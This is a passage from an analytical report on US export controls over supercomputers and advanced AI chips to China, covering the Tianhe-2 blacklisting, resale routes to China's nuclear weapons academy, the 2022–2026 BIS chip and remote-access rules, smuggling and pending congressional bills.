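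## Tianhe-2 and China's nuclear weapons laboratory

The speed limits of the 1990s failed partly because buyers could link ordinary processors into large machines. Chinese engineers built Tianhe-2 this way, and it ranked first on the TOP500 list in June 2013. It contained 32,000 of Intel's Xeon server processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, which take over bulk arithmetic from the main processors. Intel (2013) gave its peak speed as 54.9 petaflops. Limits on the speed of finished computers could not have stopped it, because no American company had sold one. The US government instead tried to cut off the organisations that built and ran it.

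The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built Tianhe-2 with the Chinese server maker Inspur, and the machine stood in a national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. It cost about $390 million, mostly paid by the city government, according to *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015), an analysis in the newsletter Sovereign Data. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), Intel discounted the chips by nearly 70% and hoped to earn more from an upgrade planned for 2015. The upgrade would have added more of the same chips and doubled the machine's peak speed to 110 petaflops.

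### The notice of February 2015

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship these chips to Inspur for certain supercomputer projects. Intel stopped the shipments and applied for a licence, which the department refused that autumn (Hsu, 2015, *U.S. Blacklisting of China's Supercomputers May Backfire*). Intel's spokesman said the company didn't believe it had needed a licence and stressed that the chips were off-the-shelf products sold worldwide (Xinhua, 2015, *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China*).

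On 18 February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. The listing meant that exporters needed a licence to send them any item subject to US export rules. Few people noticed the change until April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) makes the public case against the four in two sentences. According to the notice, NUDT used American chips and circuit boards to build Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A, and the two computers "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The notice gives no users, programs or dates. Under US export rules, "nuclear explosive activities" include maintaining nuclear weapons as well as designing and testing them, so the charge could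 describe the kind of work Livermore does on El Capitan.

A committee of officials from several departments decides on listings by majority vote. It must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US interests, but it doesn't have to publish those facts. The committee did not reply when journalists asked why it had chosen these four, according to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. BIS promised to review licence applications for the four case by case, but in the same notice it set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it accused of helping a militant group.

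In 2017 researchers at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing wrote about the role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2 and in the analysis of nuclear reactors. The institute is affiliated with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists says it does calculations for warhead design. This suggests that weapons scientists knew the machine well, but it doesn't show that they ran weapons codes on it, because reactor analysis is ordinary civilian work.

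### China's reply

The Chinese side said little about the accusation itself. An employee of the Guangzhou centre told a reporter, "We are not very clear on this situation," according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Tianhe-2's designers said it served scientific research, such as work on genomes, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China*. The state news agency, Xinhua, relied on foreign critics of the ban and presented it as an apparent attempt to stifle competition.

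By June 2014 Tianhe-2 had about 120 clients, with projects in astrophysics, climate and earthquake research. That makes the designers' account credible, but a computer with so many clients could easily have served a weapons institute too, so the two governments' accounts are compatible.

On 31 July 2015 China announced that Chinese companies would need licences to export supercomputers faster than 8 teraflops, less than a four-thousandth of Tianhe-2's speed in the rankings. IEEE Spectrum suggested this might be partly a response to the blacklisting. China exported few such machines, so the rule had little effect on the United States.

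### Chinese processors

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps edit the TOP500 list, predicted in April 2015 that the ban would speed up development of a Chinese processor. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine with no American chips, took first place on the list. It was about five times as fast as Titan, then the fastest American computer, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How China built world's fastest computer without US chips*.

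The listing can't have led China to develop TaihuLight's processor. The machine appeared only 16 months later, too soon for China to have designed a new processor and built a huge computer around it, and a centre in Jinan had run a machine on an earlier Sunway chip since 2011. The Chinese government already wanted to stop depending on foreign suppliers, for much the same reasons that the US government is wary of Chinese equipment. The ban gave China another reason to keep funding its own chips.

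Tianhe-2's upgrade is better evidence of the ban's effect. NUDT developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and by 2018 had replaced the Xeon Phi chips with it while keeping the machine's Intel Xeon processors. The peak speed rose to about 100 petaflops, so the university got most of the planned speed about three years late.

Domestic chips also had weaknesses that the TOP500 ranking did not show. TaihuLight was nearly three times as fast as the original Tianhe-2 on the TOP500 test, but on the test that depends on memory speed it reached less than 0.5 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2. A laboratory that moved to TaihuLight would also have had to rewrite much of its software for an unusual processor.

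### The listings of 2019 and 2021

By 2019 the United States had begun to extend its export restrictions beyond organisations that bought American chips to the Chinese companies that designed replacements.

| Date | Added to the Entity List | Stated reason | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | China Academy of Engineering Physics and its institutes | None given | Case by case |
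| February 2015 | NUDT and three national supercomputing centres | Computers believed to serve nuclear explosive activities | Case by case |
| June 2019 | The computer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and an army-owned institute in Wuxi | Military customers or ownership, or links to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
| June 2020 | Ten affiliates of the academy | Buying American goods for activities contrary to US interests | Presumption of denial |
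| April 2021 | Four more national supercomputing centres and three chip designers | Support for the military, its modernisation or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) also shows how easily a listed buyer could get around the rule. NUDT had kept buying goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that weren't on the list. The link to NUDT was easy to spot, since "Guofang Keji" is Chinese for "defence technology" and the addresses were all in the same city, but a supplier that searched the list for the exact name would have found nothing.

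The designers listed in 2021 included Phytium, whose processors NUDT used, and the Shanghai centre that designed the Sunway chips. In a statement published by the US Department of Commerce (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing "vital for the development of many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", naming nuclear and hypersonic ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), was vaguer than the one in 2015. The bureau accused all seven entities together of supporting Chinese military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction, without specifying which of them, if any, it connected with nuclear weapons. According to Janes, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian rejected the listings as an effort to suppress China's high-technology companies.

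This listing was potentially more damaging than the ban on Intel's sales, because Chinese chip designers relied on American design software and on foreign factories that used American technology. But the supply chain was hard to police, since the same chip can run a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer, as the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) noted in an item on Phytium and hypersonic missiles.

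Chinese centres also stopped advertising their fastest machines. In 2021 specialists reported that China had two exascale computers, a new Sunway and Tianhe-3, but the operators didn't enter them in the TOP500 list. Foreign scientists learned about the new Sunway mainly from research papers, one of which won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The operators never fully explained their silence, but they probably wanted to avoid further sanctions, since a top ranking had made Tianhe-2 an obvious target. The *Sovereign Data* analysis had warned in 2015 that breaking ties between the two industries would make Chinese supercomputing harder to observe.

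The LineShine entry of June 2026 ended this silence. Five years earlier, the United States had put the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, the city where LineShine is located, on the Entity List.

### The academy and its resellers

The China Academy of Engineering Physics is China's counterpart to the American nuclear weapons laboratories. It is based mainly in Sichuan province and researches, develops and tests the country's nuclear weapons. Its physicists helped develop China's first hydrogen bomb. The United States listed it on 30 June 1997, in the same notice as the two Russian laboratories that had bought American computers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) named the academy's computing centre and the Beijing institute whose researchers later wrote about Tianhe-2.

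The academy kept buying American chips after the listing. Lin and Strumpf reviewed the academy's procurement documents and found at least a dozen purchases of chips from Intel, Nvidia and others since 2020 (*China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023). A tender from November 2020 was for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips. Many of the purchases went to the academy's laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

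In at least 34 papers from the previous decade, the academy's researchers mentioned using American chips. Nuclear experts thought that the research in at least seven could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. Six of these concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress small fuel capsules, and the seventh had applications in fluid dynamics and explosions. Fusion research has civilian aims too, but weapons laboratories, including American ones, use it to check their codes against experiments. The papers are therefore reasonable evidence that the chips were used for research relevant to weapons, but not that they were used to simulate weapons.

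One of the fusion papers, from 2022, describes calculations with an Intel Core i7 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, both gaming computer parts. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) points out that the card uses the same basic chip as one of Nvidia's data centre products.

The academy got around the listing through resale. Intel or Nvidia sells chips to a distributor, which has many lawful customers. A server maker or retailer in China buys some of the chips, and small local companies then bid for the academy's tenders. American rules require a licence for this last sale too, but a seller in China is unlikely to apply for one and has little reason to fear American prosecution. The manufacturer may be several transactions away and not know who the final buyer is. Versions of the chips the academy wanted were available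 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

In 2021 the world spent $556 billion on chips, and buyers in China accounted for over a third. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the *Journal* that the restrictions were "insanely difficult" to enforce overseas. Some chips could also fall outside the rules entirely, because American companies have many of their designs manufactured abroad.

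The academy had a second route to American goods. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that ten organisations the academy owned, ran or was closely connected with had been buying them. Several had names that suggested trading companies. One, Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics, had an address at 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) also added to the academy's own entry. BIS had listed the academy 23 years earlier, but only then replaced case-by-case review of its licence applications with a presumption of denial.

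The purchases were small compared with a supercomputer. The November 2020 tender included four Nvidia V100 chips, which together perform about 28 trillion double-precision operations per second. Even if each Intel processor added 2 trillion, the whole order would have had less than 1% of Tianhe-2's peak speed. But the four V100s alone would have exceeded the Cox committee's threshold for a complete three-dimensional weapon model, roughly one trillion operations per second, many times over, although today's laboratories want far more detailed models.

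### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later procurement records suggest that resale remains common, although most of the named buyers are universities. The 2023 review is still the best public evidence on the academy itself. The business intelligence firm WireScreen examined about 3,800 Chinese records for the *New York Times* and found about 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units sought Nvidia products. These included units working on simulations of nuclear explosions, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. The requests don't prove that the chips were delivered, and many of the records concerned a single server with eight processors. Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems use far more.

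The Wire China reported in July 2026 that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's public list of partners had won contracts since 2022 with blacklisted or military-linked bodies. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records didn't show that every deal included them. Nvidia said that joining its partner network doesn't mean a company receives its products.

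The most specific case came in November 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two of Nvidia's H200 chips for its management school through a local supplier, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips cost 874,700 yuan, or roughly $65,000 each. According to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, AFP found a notice of a second purchase of two chips, for the cybersecurity school. The notice later disappeared from the university's site.

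The same university rented time on H200 and other Nvidia chips through five contracts with Chinese companies. Renting is harder to control than resale because the chips can stay with a company that isn't on the list.

### Delay, cost or a change of supplier

The 2015 listing probably delayed China's weapons work very little. Tianhe-2's clients were using only 34% of its capacity in mid-2014, so weapons scientists were unlikely to be short of time on it. Doubling its capacity would have helped mainly with calculations large enough to fill the machine, and could at most have halved their running time. By 2016 China also had another supercomputer, TaihuLight.

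The burden on China was more substantial, because it had to develop accelerators that it could otherwise have bought cheaply, and scientists had to adapt their programs to them. American laboratories expect moving weapons codes to new hardware to take years. Their counterparts at the Chinese academy presumably face similar work, but no public source shows how much of it they have done.

The best-supported effect of the listing is a change of supplier, at least for the largest machines. The *Sovereign Data* analysis expected China to get Intel chips on the world market, and it was right about small orders. But NUDT designed its own chips instead of buying tens of thousands of Xeon Phis through resellers. An order that large would have been harder to hide and would have depended on Intel for support, so the listing seems to have blocked chips for supercomputers but not for workstations and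 small servers. Beijing's wish for domestic chips may explain part of the difference.

Washington lost some insight and leverage when Intel stopped supplying Tianhe-2, because until then Americans had known what was in the machine and could refuse the next shipment. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, wrote in 2015 that he had come to oppose the old export limits on computer speed for a similar reason, namely that the health of the US computer industry mattered more than a lead over any one country.

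Refusing to help China simulate its weapons is also in tension with the test ban, because a government that can't simulate with confidence has more reason to test. The NPT doesn't forbid others to help China maintain its weapons, since China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. But the Pentagon estimated in 2022 that China might have 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from just over 400. Officials had good reason not to help with an expansion on that scale, even if their refusal mostly made it more expensive.

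After the *Journal*'s findings, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promised a review of how BIS enforces its rules in the committee's *McCaul on Reports China's Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist who had examined the academy's papers for the newspaper, proposed that distributors shouldn't sell such technology when they don't know the end user. For graphics cards on shopping sites, that would be close to a ban on retail sales. The United States had already gone further for the most powerful chips in October 2022, when it required licences for sales to anyone in China.

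## The United States chip rules from October 2022 to the end of 2026

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, and China's nuclear weapons academy had got round it by buying through resellers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring companies to get a licence to send the most powerful chips to any buyer in China, and said it would refuse most applications.

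In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls by accusing China of using advanced chips and supercomputers to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing including for WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). It named nuclear weapons first among its examples, and a passage on chip factories mentioned the "computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions". BIS also cited military planning, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which have more to do with artificial intelligence than with physics.

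BIS also explained why it no longer wanted its controls to depend on knowing the buyer's purpose. Its older controls on Americans helping foreign weapons programmes mostly applied only to people who knew they were doing so. China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made it harder to know whether a buyer was part of a weapons programme.

### What the 2022 rule controlled

A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed. The rate of data exchange matters because thousands of chips work together to train a large AI model. The score was the number of trillions of operations the chip could perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scored 300 × 16 = 4,800, as did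 one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip could work with several sizes of number, its highest score counted.

Factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, so BIS claimed authority over foreign products too. Exporting a chip from a Taiwanese factory to China requires an American licence if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including those it had linked to Tianhe-2. It also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

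The rule also includes a separate end-use control on supercomputers. Nobody may supply certain listed goods without a licence if they know that the goods will help to design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. No exceptions apply, even for replacement parts. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal unless the user in China belongs to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries.

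BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 petaflops in single precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. In its example, the racks measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, so 400 of them fill the space and cover 6,400 square feet of floor.

The restriction applies whatever the machine's purpose, to a Chinese weather centre as much as to a weapons laboratory. So BIS doesn't need the kind of evidence of weapons work that it claimed to have about Tianhe-2. The original Tianhe-2, with a peak of 54.9 petaflops, would have fallen outside the rule's definition of a supercomputer, and a 2018 upgrade brought it to about the limit.

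The speed at which a computer counts as a supercomputer under the rules is about 100,000 times what the Cox committee thought a complete three-dimensional weapon model needed. A weapons laboratory could therefore do a great deal of work on a computer below that limit, although it would still have trouble buying the fastest chips for it.

The definition's limit on space presumably separates a single, closely connected machine from a large data centre whose computers do unrelated jobs. As chips get faster, more machines meet the definition. El Capitan could reach 100 petaflops with about 400 of its 11,000 nodes.

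BIS expected the new chip limits to bring about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, and the section that contains the supercomputer control to bring only five.

### Total Processing Performance

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by selling Chinese customers versions of its AI chips that calculated quickly but exchanged data more slowly than the limit. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange condition. It also simplified the calculation and called the score Total Processing Performance (TPP):

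TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-add operations per second) × (bits in each number)

The formula includes the 2 because a multiply-add, the basic step in most AI calculations, consists of a multiplication and an addition. The rules control any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also control chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more that pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, fast chips.

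For example, Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from the generation before Blackwell, performs about 495 trillion multiply-adds per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's published figures. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

The H200 also does double-precision arithmetic, at 34 teraflops. That speed would give a TPP score of 34 × 64, or about 2,200, which doesn't count because it is lower than the 16-bit score. Nvidia could remove the chip's double-precision circuits without changing its TPP, but the chip would then be much less useful for most physics codes.

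The table ranks five chips by TPP, using the makers' peak speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Double-precision speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | Above 21,000 | About 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 82 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 34 |
| AMD MI300A, the processor in El Capitan | 15,700 | 61 |
| Nvidia V100, which the Chinese academy sought in 2020 | 1,800 | 7 |

Blackwell Ultra drops from first place to last, behind the 2017 V100, when the chips are ranked by double-precision speed. Nvidia's H200 and the processor in El Capitan have almost the same TPP, but the El Capitan chip is nearly twice as fast in double precision. If it could do only double-precision arithmetic, its TPP would be 61 × 64, or about 3,900, which is under the limit of 4,800. A US rule could therefore control every leading AI chip but not a chip that did only physics simulation at El Capitan's speed.

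In practice the gap is smaller than this suggests, because most chips that are fast at double-precision arithmetic are also fast at AI arithmetic and so have a high TPP. Software methods such as Barad's also make a chip like Blackwell Ultra more useful for simulation than its double-precision speed implies.

The definition of a supercomputer allows for this because it includes a single-precision limit. About 3,000 H200s would reach 200 petaflops in single precision and 100 in double precision. If those chips had the same single-precision speed but Blackwell Ultra's low ratio of double to single precision, the cluster would still count as a supercomputer, although its double-precision speed would be only about 3 petaflops, roughly 6% of the original Tianhe-2's. The end-use control thus applies to large AI clusters as well as to machines for physics.

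In the October 2023 revision, BIS also extended the licence requirement for chips to many countries besides China, but presumed it would approve sales to most of them. It extended the supercomputer control to all countries under a US arms embargo, a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules now also covered companies headquartered in those countries, wherever their offices were, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid them by taking delivery elsewhere.

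### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security again changed the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and for the firms that package finished chips.

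BIS published the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Trusted allies would get chips easily, hostile countries would get none, and all others would have quotas of computing power (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). The rule also controlled exports of the trained weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

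According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule because it burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. The government never enforced the rule, but it stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

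In December 2025 the administration went further and approved sales of H200s to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS would review applications from exporters in the United States case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 and the MI325X.

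The exporter had to show that the sale wouldn't delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export. The Chinese buyer had to check its own customers, and the exporter had to list any remote users from eight places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter also had to certify that no end-use or end-user control prohibited the sale.

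Because these terms were written around AI, BIS continued to refuse Blackwell Ultra, which does little double-precision arithmetic, but would consider the MI325X, the fastest chip in the table at double-precision work. About 1,200 MI325Xs would reach the 100 petaflops that define a supercomputer. The limit on memory speed is more relevant to physics, but the MI325X is below that limit too.

Few Chinese buyers can now benefit from the January terms. Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

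### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. It can send its data and programs to a data centre in another country, pay for computing time and download the results. Export law mostly regulates the movement of goods, and renting computing time doesn't move the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such a customer on that scale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions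 on future purchases. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because BIS decided that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is a concession to large Chinese internet companies, but it may be hard to police, since recommendation systems and other AI models run on the same chips.

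The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters don't need one if they report what they are doing. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere. It threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

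In 2026 BIS again cited weapons of mass destruction among its reasons. In 2022 it had written about calculations for weapons design and testing, but now it was concerned that advanced AI, which the 2026 rule calls "super intelligence" under a presidential order, could help develop more effective weapons.

The rule would still cover a weapons institute that rented a large amount of computing for ordinary simulation, but such an institute has good reason not to rent, because it would have to put secret codes and perhaps test data on a computer in a foreign country. The computer's owner or a foreign intelligence service might read them there. Renting is therefore a bigger gap in the controls on AI than in the controls on weapons simulation, except perhaps for unclassified research such as the fusion papers from China's academy.

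Renters could also split a large job among several data centres, so that none supplies a significant volume. Defenders of the rule can answer that it requires data centres to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. That helps against front companies but depends on many private firms doing the checks properly. A bank or cloud company can check a customer's registration documents more easily than it can find out who is really paying.

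### The bills before Congress

The House of Representatives has passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access itself if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, whereas the November rule attaches conditions to the export and use of the chips.

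Congress had not enacted any of the main chip bills by 5 December 2026, but three were close to passing. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three needed, had agreed on 3 December to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but both chambers still had to vote on this one.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
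|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access by Chinese AI companies | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict foreign companies' sales of chipmaking tools to China if talks with allies don't produce matching controls | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or monitor exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence bill |
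| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access directly | Passed by the House |

According to Kasanmascheff, an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act would have required the Commerce Department to give congressional committees 30 days' notice before approving certain licences, and Congress could have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. A fixed ban is simpler and doesn't require Congress to act on each sale.

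Negotiators softened the Match Act to please equipment makers. Companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, will need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned this work.

### Smuggling

Critics of the controls point out that banned chips still reach China, and Chinese procurement records support them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and one of Nvidia's major customers, helped provide restricted chips to China. Reports that a former Megaspeed executive was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led Huang to resign briefly in November and added to pressure in Congress for tighter rules.

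It is unclear from the allegations how many chips, if any, got through. A typical server with eight H200s has a combined double-precision speed of 272 teraflops, so about 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, would match the peak of the original Tianhe-2. Training a leading AI model takes far more chips, so a smuggling network too small to matter much to China's AI industry could still supply enough for a useful physics supercomputer.

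Defenders of the controls reply that they still make chips more expensive and supply less reliable, and that a buyer of smuggled chips can't count on repairs, software support or a second delivery. This argument is reasonable for very large orders, like the one for Tianhe-2's upgrade, but weaker for a weapons laboratory that wants a few hundred chips and will pay a high price. Defenders also favour checks on where exported chips are, which the Chip Security Act would require.

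### Chinese chips

The controls may also encourage China to make the chips it can't buy. The LineShine supercomputer gives this objection some support, because China built it even though the end-use control clearly applied. The Shenzhen centre that houses it was one of the 28 organisations under the stricter rule of 2022, and the machine's ranking speed is about 22 times the limit in BIS's definition of a supercomputer.

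Defenders of the rules can point out that one supercomputer is weak evidence of China's total supply of chips. El Capitan, which is almost as fast, has about 44,000 processors, and a country might produce that many good processors and still be unable to supply a large AI industry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes China as short of chips. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind that of the United States, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without American advances to learn from. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best model with public weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills.

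The chip shortage probably hurts AI much more than weapons work. Any state with nuclear weapons laboratories gives them priority, and one or two large machines would meet much of their demand. A shortage that keeps ten Chinese AI companies from training larger models might not delay the academy at all. The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more in the long run because they limit how quickly China can improve its own processors. The Match Act aims to tighten these controls.

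### Lost sales

The chip rules cost American and allied companies business. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

Companies also complained to BIS that the rules were too complex. One said that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that others would refuse lawful sales out of caution. Another estimated that the rules affected tens of millions of separate items. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would take over the market.

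The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that the rules were too hard to follow but simplified some of them. It agreed that American companies shouldn't face restrictions that their foreign rivals escape. It also refused to give companies six months' notice of such rules, because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts.

American chipmakers may lose little revenue from restrictions on their most advanced chips while demand exceeds supply, because they can sell those chips elsewhere. The January 2026 terms are written for such a shortage, since they require exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. The long-term loss is harder to estimate. China's supercomputer builders turned to domestic processors after 2015, and its AI companies could do the same. The United States would then lose both the sales and its leverage over those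 companies.

### Whether computing power measures the danger

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the premise of the chip rules, that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into training it. They call this belief the "LLM mirage" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They argue that Chinese companies have trained strong models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on chips that met the export rules, and that small systems can also be effective weapons. Ukraine's army uses models about one-thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips with about one-fourteenth of the H200's power. Researchers have also built a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

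Gupta and Reddie also object that Washington never defined the military use it wanted to prevent, so officials could move the export limit whenever their priorities changed. The decision to allow H200 sales to China fits this account fairly well, because the case for selling rested on American leadership in AI and nobody had to show that the chips had become less useful to China's armed forces. Gupta and Reddie would define a weapon by its intended use and demonstrated abilities, and would test AI systems directly.

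Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthen the objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above that figure. A rule based only on that threshold would have missed several of the year's most capable models.

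Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and this is the defenders' main answer. Besides any single training run, a laboratory runs thousands of experiments to find better algorithms and serves millions of users. Chip controls limit all of this work, while a threshold on training runs limits only one part of it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wants to keep a threshold but lower it to 10^25 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

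Shortages of computing power are also less damaging than they look. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If each step took ten times as much, a country with half its rival's computing power would be about a third of a step behind, and one with a hundredth would be two steps behind. Controls that halve China's supply of chips would therefore slow it only slightly, but much stricter ones could slow it a great deal.

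Some American supporters of the controls accept a modest effect because they want time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

The case for measuring compute is stronger in weapons simulation than in AI, because no known algorithm removes the extra work that a finer grid requires. But the same chips are much more useful to the Chinese academy, which has test data, than to a state that has none. TPP and the supercomputer limit are easy to check, but neither accounts for this difference. GAO's complaint about the speed limits of the 1990s still partly applies, since in 2022 BIS named the modelling of nuclear explosions but didn't say how fast a computer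 has to be for that work.

BIS could better target chips useful for simulating nuclear weapons by adding a limit on their double-precision and memory speeds, much as APP does for the double-precision speed of whole computers. The limit would cover the MI325X and other chips well suited to physics, but also chips that weather services and universities need. A Chinese laboratory could respond by rewriting some of its codes to use lower precision, which would take years but not require a licence.

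## Tracking chips and checking what they compute

An export licence depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Once a chip has arrived, its owner can send it to another country or let someone else use it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, said that advanced chips were easy to smuggle and that nobody could determine where an exported chip was or who owned it. Since then, Nvidia has begun to locate some of its chips remotely, and Congress is close to requiring checks on all advanced chips sold abroad.

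A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. One server in a data centre could be running a storm forecast while another runs a weapons code.

### The Chip Security Act

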